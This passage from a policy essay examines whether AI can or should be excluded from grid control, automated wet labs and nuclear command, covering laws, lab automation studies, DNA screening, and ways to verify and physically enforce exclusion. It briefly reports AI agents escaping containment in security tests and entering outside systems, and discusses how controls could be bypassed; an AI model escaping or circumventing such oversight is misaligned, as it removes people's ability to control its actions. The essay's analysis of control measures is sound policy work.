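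Montana's act defines AI to cover only machine learning. Such a system is "critical" if it is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. The act also exempts cybersecurity tools, systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, and programs that give information or recommendations in ordinary language under a policy against unlawful content. The last exemption would cover most control-room assistants. The act might also obstruct an exclusion rule, because it requires any state or local restriction on the lawful use of computing that infringes property or free expression to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Keeping a city's power on would presumably be a compelling interest, but the government would still have to show that no milder restriction would work.

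The joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 comes closest to excluding AI, although it is voluntary. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual operation.

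The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so the AI system can read measurements but has no standing connection back in. It can then give advice but has no path for sending commands, and an engineer can check this by looking at how the network is built. This guidance helps with the wording of the Athens red line, which would deny AI "direct access" to infrastructure.

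The agencies adopt the U.S. Code's definition of AI and read it very broadly. They count ladder logic, the step-by-step rules that engineers have long written for industrial controllers, as a form of AI that doesn't use machine learning. This breadth matters less in voluntary guidance than it would in a ban, and the agencies direct most of their advice at machine learning, language models and agents.

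Most of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and don't address whether a company may use it, as a commentator at Energy Central points out. But a company that connects AI to a protected system still has to meet the ordinary security requirements.

### What exclusion would cost

A ban on learned forecasts could require grid operators to keep more power in reserve. As a rough example, suppose a grid with 50,000 megawatts of demand keeps 3,000 megawatts in reserve, and its forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 2%, or 1,000 megawatts, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve in about 0.13% of hours, or 12 hours a year. If the ban raised the typical error to 3%, that would happen in about 2.3% of hours, or 200 hours a year. To get back to 12 hours, the operator would need another 1,500 megawatts of reserve, the output of one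 or two large power stations.

These numbers are invented, and operators can correct a bad day-ahead forecast as the hour approaches. Real errors also cluster in extreme weather, when a learned model has few past examples to learn from. Operators therefore have good reason to keep a simpler forecast running alongside the model and to hold more reserve before a storm. A ban is harder to justify, because it would make the forecast worse on ordinary days and might not improve it on extreme ones.

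When learned software handles fast control, opening breakers or adjusting generators within seconds, nobody can catch a mistake before it takes effect. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The benefits are also less certain, because there are few documented uses and the known weaknesses in Spain, such as manually switched reactors and badly chosen settings, have conventional remedies. A rule against giving learned software sole command of large blocks of generation would therefore sacrifice little at present, provided it did not restrict ordinary automation.

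Keeping AI out of grid control could do more harm in the future. A grid with millions of batteries and solar panels may become too complicated for engineers to coordinate with fixed settings, and a learned controller might then prevent more blackouts than it caused. A company could gather evidence by running such a controller without letting it control anything and comparing its choices with what the existing equipment did. But this would not show how the grid would have responded to the controller's commands, especially in a rare emergency.

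Suppliers may also put AI into power grids before regulators decide whether to allow it. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to require suppliers by contract to give details of these features and let operators switch them off. To obey an exclusion rule, a power company would first have to find out which of its equipment contains learned software.

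## Wet labs and experiments run by software

A relay on the power grid may have a tenth of a second to act, but most laboratory experiments can wait until someone arrives in the morning. Requiring a person to approve what software does therefore disrupts a laboratory much less than a control room. The harder questions for wet labs are which ones are dangerous enough to cover, and whether an AI system that only sends text is "in" a laboratory.

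### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a team wants a protein that sticks to a virus and stops it from entering cells, as a first step towards a drug. The work follows a cycle, and AI can enter at any point in it:

1. *Design.* The team chooses candidate proteins. Software can propose them.
2. *Ordering.* Someone buys chemicals, cells and the DNA that encodes each candidate. An AI agent with an account and a budget could place the order.
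3. *Running.* A person or a robot mixes and incubates the samples. AI can write the robot's instructions or tell the person what to do.
4. *Measuring.* An instrument records how well each candidate sticks. Learned software may interpret the images or discard readings that look wrong.
5. *Choosing the next experiment.* A scientist or a program studies the results and decides what to try next.

Five common arrangements divide this work differently:

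| Arrangement | Who chooses the experiment | Who handles the material | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | A person, from the software's suggestions | A person or a robot, later | Often |
| Robot on a fixed script | A person | The robot | No |
| Cloud lab, which customers operate remotely | The customer | Robots | No |
| Self-driving lab | Software | Robots, with people loading supplies | Usually |
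| Person following a model's instructions | The person, though the model may decide in practice | The person | Yes |

A ban on "automated laboratories" would therefore close many labs that use no AI, but it would not cover a student who carries out whatever experiments a chatbot suggests. Governments sometimes group all this machinery together. In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed limits on American investment in certain foreign technologies, including "hardware, robotics, or software for automated scientific discovery or experimentation", according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The category explicitly includes cloud labs and laboratory automation. That breadth suits a rule meant to slow a rival's industry, but a safety rule with the same wording would treat a robot that fills test tubes the same as an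 AI that chooses what goes into them.

### From Coscientist to a robotic lab in Boston

In December 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, an early language-model agent for laboratory work, in *Nature*. They built it on GPT-4 and gave it web search, equipment manuals and the ability to run code. When they asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, it looked up the chemistry, chose ingredients from those available and wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The reactions worked. People still carried the sample plates between instruments but did not make the decisions.

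OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, later ran a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and other ingredients chosen from dozens of options. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, the robots made them and measured how much the test protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

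*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in six months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Both report a 40% saving. The best earlier recipe cost $698 per gram of protein, and the new one cost $422.

After the third round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the earlier record. Performance jumped in the next round, but nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff prepared by hand. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein.

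People also kept control of the materials. GPT-5 could use only listed ingredients, in permitted volumes, and a program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The software designed the experiments and chose the next ones, but when GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, staff decided which to buy and added those to the list. Smith and colleagues describe the list as a way to make sure experiments would run, but it was also a safety control, because no combination of those ingredients was likely to hurt anyone outside the room.

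The specimen rule would make the project illegal only if making a glowing protein "poses a deadly threat", which it plainly doesn't. A rule that kept AI out of all wet labs would forbid the project.

### Designs that arrive as text

Much AI work in biology involves no robot. A general-purpose language model can design new proteins, often with help from specialised biology models that supply sequences or choose candidates, and the laboratory that makes the proteins receives only text.

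Most of the designs can fail and the project may still succeed. Suppose each design has an 11% chance of binding to its target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 works is then

$$1 - 0.89^{20} \approx 0.90$$

Some targets are much harder than others. Anthropic had its Claude models design proteins and paid two outside laboratories to test 1,320 of them against 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 354 bound, or 27%, but none of the 90 designs for one notoriously smooth protein did. Specialised software can do better on some kinds of molecule. *Latent-X* (Latent Labs Team, 2025) reports success rates above 90% for small ring-shaped molecules on every target tested. These rates come from different targets and tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they do show that a rule written around chatbots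 would miss some of the most capable design software.

In Anthropic's case, Claude sent out sequences, and people at other companies made and measured the proteins. Whether Claude was "in" those laboratories depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. A designer that never operates equipment is irrelevant to preventing accidents, such as a robot spilling infected material. But if the rule is meant to prevent dangerous products, the designer matters most, and the robot hardly matters because a person could do the same mixing by hand.

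A rule against AI that "controls" laboratory equipment would address only accidents. To cover AI-generated designs as well, the rule would have to forbid laboratories from making anything an AI had proposed. A contract laboratory can't tell whether a chemist or a language model wrote the string of letters it receives, so it would have to ask every customer how the string was produced.

### Novices with a chatbot

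An arrangement in which a person follows a model's instructions at the bench is the hardest to exclude, because the only equipment it needs is a phone. It also worries many biosecurity specialists, who fear that AI could give untrained people skills that used to take years to learn. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

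The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random had access to language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had safety training but no technical instruction. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block some questions about biology, were turned off.

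The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, a difference well within chance. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% without it), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

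Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, the group with AI came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The trial also left out some obstacles a real novice would face, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do each task separately.

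The bigger limit is the age of the models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models got more of it right. This weakens the interpretation that participants' poor manual skills were the real barrier and that better models would not help. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model from June 2026 beat every earlier one on three of its four tests of biological knowledge, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

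Good scores on computer-based tests don't guarantee success in the laboratory. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the trial began. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, but it tested them only on computer-based problems. Hong and colleagues saw nothing like a fourfold gain in the laboratory. We don't know how much of this gap remains with late-2026 models, and that is probably the most important missing number in this field for a legislator.

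### How biologists already sort laboratories by danger

Biologists have spent decades grading the danger of their work, and their main tools make no mention of AI.

*Biosafety levels* describe how carefully a laboratory must contain what it handles. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and a teaching laboratory at this level may need little more than a sink and a door. Level 2 covers moderate hazards, including many common human infections. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. Level 4 is for germs such as the Ebola virus, which are often fatal and may have no treatment. Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Level 2. Only a small minority of laboratories work at Levels 3 and 4.

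*Lists of agents* name pathogens and toxins and restrict who may have them. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it holds anything on the list, and people with access must pass a security check. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service found no single federal law that enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond this programme. Most other oversight, including much of the biosafety system, relies on guidance, funding conditions and self-regulation.

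*Screening of DNA orders* applies earlier, before the DNA is made. Laboratories often buy custom DNA from companies. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if something matches, the company looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, complains that firms that skip the check can win the order.

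The legal status of screening changed a month ago. A 2024 framework had already made it a condition of federal research funding, but relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a policy that has penalties attached. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main terms:

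- Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
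- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for its part (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and companies, and a later administration could revise it. In the U.S. Senate, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules for DNA suppliers. Neither it nor a House bill with similar aims has passed. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening compulsory. These companies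 have an interest in a rule that puts the burden on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

An American rule also has limited reach abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers.

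### A rule about the material or a rule about the machine

The table compares a ban on AI in wet labs with a narrower ban on AI that operates laboratory equipment, and with the existing controls on materials. A "listed" pathogen is one on the select agent list.

| Case | No AI in wet labs | No AI operating lab equipment | Controls on materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 directs robots that make a glowing protein | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
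| A model designs a possible drug and a contract laboratory makes it | **Arguable** | Allowed | Allowed, once the DNA order passes screening |
| A novice follows a chatbot while growing harmless cells | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A robot on a fixed script grows a listed pathogen | Allowed | Allowed | Registration and security checks |
| An expert with no AI grows a listed pathogen | Allowed | Allowed | Registration and security checks |
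| A self-driving lab experiments on a listed pathogen | Forbidden | Forbidden | Registration and security checks |

In the first five cases, the controls on materials match the danger much better than the bans on AI do. The controls leave the harmless work alone and cover the listed pathogen whether a person or a robot handles it, while the bans tend to restrict the harmless work and miss the pathogen.

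Registration would apply to a self-driving lab, but the security check was designed for people who enter the room, and it isn't obvious how it would apply to software that directs robots from elsewhere. A vetted scientist could hold the registration while nobody reviewed what the software had the robots do with the pathogen. Here, a rule about AI would cover something that a list of materials does not.

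Whoever writes a list also has to know what to put on it. Most screening programs check whether a sequence resembles a known threat, and Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable as AI designs sequences unlike anything in nature. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio are optimistic about better screening but accept that technical advances could one day make it less dependable than they had hoped.

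A rule based on what researchers are trying to produce, such as a germ that spreads more easily, instead of what they start with could fill part of this gap. The United States adopted such a policy for risky research in 2024, and President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether officials had finished the revision. Such a rule requires someone to predict an experiment's result, which is difficult when the experiment is meant to discover it. Prediction is even harder in a self-driving lab, where the software may choose the next experiment overnight.

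### Medicine, vaccines and unsupervised synthesis

Excluding AI from all wet labs would hold back useful work and add very little safety. Proteins that bind a chosen target are a common starting point for medicines, and cheaper protein production lets researchers test more of them. None of the results from OpenAI, Ginkgo or Anthropic is a treatment, and most candidates fail before they become medicines. But the work would be slower without AI, and patients would wait longer for new treatments.

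Limiting the ban to Levels 3 and 4 would spare most of this research. The ban would still affect people who study the most dangerous infections, including those who develop vaccines against them. In an epidemic, choosing a vaccine candidate a few weeks sooner could matter a great deal. Robots can also protect staff by handling infected samples for them. To keep that protection, a drafter would have to permit the robots and ban only the software that chooses their experiments.

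The opposing fear is that software will design something, order the ingredients and have robots make it before anyone has reviewed the plan. Neither Coscientist nor GPT-5 in Boston did this, because people supplied the materials for both. Their good records are therefore little evidence of what would happen if software obtained its own materials. Harm also wouldn't require a malicious user. An agent pursuing an innocent goal could propose a hazardous intermediate step without recognising the hazard, and a check limited to whether the robots can perform the step wouldn't catch it.

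Human approval is more practical here than on the grid. The Boston project's 480 plates, spread over about 130 working days, come to fewer than four a day, which one scientist could review properly. Approving each of the 29,527 mixtures would mean about 227 decisions a day and would soon become a formality. Approving the list of ingredients takes even less effort than reviewing plates, and needs repeating only when someone adds to the list.

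That works when the ingredients are familiar chemicals. With newly designed DNA or proteins, a scientist may be unable to tell from the sequence what the product will do, so a signature adds little without screening or a specialist's assessment. Monrad and colleagues want to extend such checks beyond DNA suppliers. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other points in the supply chain, initially including automated labs and contract labs, which run experiments for hire.

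## How anyone could check that AI has been kept out

A rule against AI is harder to check than a rule about microbes. An inspector who can open a laboratory's freezer can test what is inside, but a learned model is a file of numbers on a computer that may hold thousands of other files. Checking is hardest when the computer belongs to a foreign military.

### Why missiles are easier to inspect

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the two had different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors also did not need full access to the former missile plants. They could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a plant but could not enter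 the vehicles or the site, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes on its precedents.

Software has no weight or neutron signature for an inspector to measure. Mittelsteadt (2021) adds in *AI Verification* that learned code can be too complex for an inspector to understand, that it runs without any visible sign, and that its owners guard it closely. Operators can also change a program as soon as the inspector leaves. An engineer can reinstall a deleted model from a copy in minutes, much faster than a state could rebuild banned missiles.

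Inspectors would also have many places to check. The American nuclear command system has more than 200 components, and some early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Suppose inspectors examine 20 of 200 components at random and always recognise learned software. They have a 10% chance of finding it if one component contains it, and about a 41% chance of finding at least one case if five do.

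### What inspectors could use

An auditor would probably start with records that companies already keep or could easily produce.

| Tool | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory of AI systems | What the owner knows about and admits to | Systems the owner has missed or hidden |
| List of the software components in a product | A known machine-learning library or model file | Unlisted code, or whether the product uses a listed library |
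| Procurement terms | That the supplier promised to disclose AI features or leave them out | Whether the supplier kept the promise |
| Logs | Which account sent a command, and when | What the person had read beforehand, or entries that someone deleted |
| Tests | How the system responds to the cases tried | Whether a learned model produced the response |

Even a weak record has some legal value, because an investigator who later finds an undeclared model can prove that the inventory was false.

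Tests are of limited use because a learned relay and one with fixed settings could respond identically in every trial. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that standard software tests typically confirm wanted behaviour, while ruling out unwanted behaviour is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on current tests of AI models, because they can't establish how a model is inclined to behave. An inspector would also need to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested.

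Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to inspect only part of the system. The owner and the inspectors agree on which part carries out the forbidden action, such as the weapon release on a drone. The inspectors examine that part and the routes by which commands reach it, and assume that AI may be running anywhere they can't look. The drone fails if a command can come from a part closed to them, and passes if commands can come only from a human operator's console that they have also examined. Inspectors could check a circuit breaker on the grid in the same way.

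A short gatekeeping program could block commands from the closed parts. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a program meets its specification, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) reports that the US Department of Defense has used tools of this kind on critical systems. But many existing machines are too interconnected to divide up, as Mittelsteadt concedes, so owners might have to replace them before they can use this method. The method also checks only who can send commands, so the drone would still pass if its operator typed in whatever a chatbot recommended.

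An inspector could detect later changes to a file by keeping its cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file, so the inspector can keep the hash without holding any secrets. A matching hash on the next visit shows that the file is the same, but not that the computer runs it. Every security patch also changes the hash, so a system patched monthly would need a new inspection each month.

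Some specialists would inspect chips instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis in which Baker argued that focusing on chips could make AI agreements about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. This approach suits a treaty on training the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but works badly for an exclusion rule, because a demand-forecasting model with a million parameters can run on an old laptop. Finding a specialised chip doesn't prove much either, since many ordinary processors now include circuits for neural networks.

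Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that would detect changes in the pattern of a computer's faint electromagnetic emissions. Researchers funded by the US military detected added malware more than 99% of the time with a similar method. For AI inspections, though, the sensor was only an idea in 2021. Ageing chips or nearby power lines could trigger false alarms, and few generals would let a rival attach such a sensor to a launch computer.

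### How AI reaches a system that excludes it

An honest operator could pass all these checks and still depend on AI in several ways.

Suppliers may add AI through an update. A grid company might buy an alarm display that follows hand-written rules, then install an update in which a learned model decides which alarms appear first. The company's inventory would then be wrong, perhaps without anyone there noticing. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of such changes, but the supplier may have bought the component from another firm that never agreed to do so.

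AI may also write code that contains no AI. If a programmer asks a language model for a relay's control program, reviews the result and installs it, the relay follows fixed rules. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes only rules "defined solely by natural persons", so on a strict reading this relay may lose the exclusion, while one with identical code typed by a person keeps it. Inspecting the finished program could not show who wrote it. A drafter could avoid the problem by regulating only the software that runs in the relay and requiring the same review of all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Suppliers who use the same language model may still all install the same mistake.

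Even if every government agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command, staff could still consult a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group after talks among experts from five nuclear powers, expects that the people who brief a leader would still use AI to gather their material quickly. An employer can block chatbots on office computers and ban phones from a control room, but it can't easily find out what a planner asked a chatbot at home.

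Data may have passed through an AI model before it reaches a system that is meant to exclude AI. A weather service may use AI for the forecast it sends to a grid company, and a learned program may choose which satellite images an analyst sees. The Arms Control Association notes that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment and be able to challenge it. Labelling such assessments would help, provided that everyone who summarised one kept the label.

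Software repairs are the least obvious route by which AI can affect a system it has been kept out of. In mid-November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, explains that AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that organisations were racing to install repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after this patching. The NSA said that its network was offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

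If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the failure of a classified network without having to run on it. For the other outages, the Associated Press reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or related to a cyberattack, and that Microsoft said AI did not cause its own. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) lists a different official explanation for each, including overloaded old equipment at the FAA and a botched internal update at Apple.

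An exclusion rule could hardly forbid operators from fixing flaws that AI has found, since attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. It could require operators to test each patch on a duplicate system before installing it, which would be sensible whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

### Physical separation

Physical separation works regardless of how a law defines AI. If no cable or radio link runs from an office network to a circuit breaker, no program on that network, whether a language model or a ten-line script, can open the breaker. An inspector can check much of this by tracing cables, without reading any code.

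Some systems need data to pass in only one direction. A one-way data link can do this with a fibre-optic cable that has a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no path for a reply. A grid company would point the link outwards, so that no command can come in. A military warning centre might point it inwards, so that satellite data can enter and secrets can't leave. But the inward link also lets in any error that an AI system upstream has put into the data.

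Hard-wired safety devices restrict what a machine can do, regardless of software commands. According to the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, designers used simple mechanical systems instead of software to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. They isolated the detonators from stray electricity, chose an arming signal that an accident was very unlikely to imitate, and used vital parts that would fail in a fire before the isolation did. In a laboratory, a mechanical lock that keeps a steriliser shut while it is under pressure gives similar protection against a bad command from an AI agent.

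Two-person controls require two people to act, such as by each turning a key, before something dangerous can happen. They prevent software from acting alone, but human checks can fail together. If five people each missed one error in ten and their checks were independent, all five would miss only one error in 100,000. In 2007, several people skipped their checks, and an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed carried no warheads. The air force did not notice for about 36 hours. Two officers' checks are also not independent if both rely on the same AI-written alert.

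Separation can also fail by accident. According to CNAS (2026), four AI developers disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. In a September 2026 assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Claude models had entered real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet.

Even a perfectly isolated system needs updates, maps and forecasts, which people carry in on a drive or type in by hand. The people who use it may also rely on AI elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute recommends an air gap, meaning no connection, between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. It also wants a second source of information wherever a learned model detects threats. The air gap would prevent a false alarm from launching a missile directly, but a president might still believe the alarm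 and order the launch, so the second source is needed too.

An air gap is harder to arrange on the grid. An engineer can isolate a protective relay, but a dispatch program needs fresh measurements and a way to send instructions.

### Checking one's own operators, and a rival's

A government can check its own operators far more thoroughly than a foreign inspector could. It can demand source code, arrive unannounced, fine companies that lie and protect employees who report violations. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" describes whistleblower programmes as a likely key part of checking treaties too. These programmes may work better than any scan for finding hidden software, because the programmer who added a model to an update knows where it is.

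Secrecy doesn't prevent domestic checks. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that regulators can set stricter standards for AI even inside classified programmes. Independent checks are harder to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear systems. Both bodies understand the systems best, but they also want the new software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits. The auditors would need very high security clearances, and the public would probably see little of what they found.

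Rivals have almost none of these powers over each other, and even a right of inspection granted by treaty can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, summarizing Fujimoto and Benz's argument, suggests that states might voluntarily agree to share model weights (the numbers inside a model), code, training data and logs, with privacy protections. That could help if a state admits to having a model. But a state that says it has none would have no weights to share, and its rivals couldn't tell whether it was honest.

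Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who said effective verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification would probably not detect a secret change to launch software in time, because the first sign of it could be a launch. But a state would gain little from secretly letting software order a nuclear strike, so its rivals might accept an unverified promise not to. Using AI to speed up warning or improve targeting offers a real advantage, so an unverified promise not to do so is worth much less.

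### What nuclear powers could tell each other

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They don't require anyone to prove that AI is absent. Current proposals include:

- *Incident hotlines.* Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated line between the American and Chinese militaries, as The Straits Times reports. One side could use it to explain that an unusual AI operation was accidental or still under investigation.
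- *Notice of exercises.* The European Leadership Network suggests that states announce exercises involving autonomous systems. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe and beyond exchange military information and announce major military activities.
- *Fail-safe reviews.* Each state would examine its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use, as the United States did in 2022, and repeat the review as it adds AI. It would not have to disclose sensitive systems.
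- *Regular reports.* The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to tell a standing group of government experts how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks.
- *Rules of conduct.* SIPRI thinks blanket bans on capabilities are unlikely, because states want the advantage. It suggests agreed procedures for dangerous encounters, like those in the American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea.

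A report or declaration is only as reliable as the government that writes it. It can still be useful, because a rival can question the details and compare one year's report with the next.

Hotlines have a poor recent record. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. In a January 2026 article that The Straits Times quotes, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University said that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days or longer.

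New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless thinks AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI questions. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. But a software update could make a specific technical promise obsolete much sooner.

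*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one between their countries. As of September, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals from Jiang and the American co-author, Melanie Sisson. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly, and each side could see for itself whether the other answered.

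## Rules narrower than a blanket ban

A blanket ban is the specimen rule with every word read broadly: no AI does any work in nuclear command, on the power grid, or in a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Its main attraction is simplicity. An inspector who finds a learned model in a launch centre has found a violation, whatever the model does and however well it works. Narrower rules allow more useful software, but somebody has to decide which software to allow.

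### The case for a bright line

In 1966 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, made a classic argument for simple prohibitions, using poison gas as the example. Two enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it. If they allow some gas, they have to agree on how much, where and against whom, and each can suspect the other of stretching the terms. "No AI in nuclear command" is appealing for the same reason.

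A blanket ban is also harder to weaken through a series of small requests. Suppose a nuclear command accepts a program that predicts when fuel pumps will fail. A year later someone wants it to rank bombers by readiness, and the year after that to recommend which ones to put on alert. Each step looks harmless compared with the one before. Under a blanket ban, an official can refuse the first request without having to find anything wrong with it.

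The most serious argument is that approving systems one by one requires judgements that nobody can yet make reliably. If each approval has a 1% chance of letting in a dangerous system, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 approvals is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Regulators can't be sure that their own figure is as low as 1%. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American civil nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), acknowledges that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Without such a method, an engineer can't show that the component meets a numerical safety limit.

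### What a blanket ban would cost

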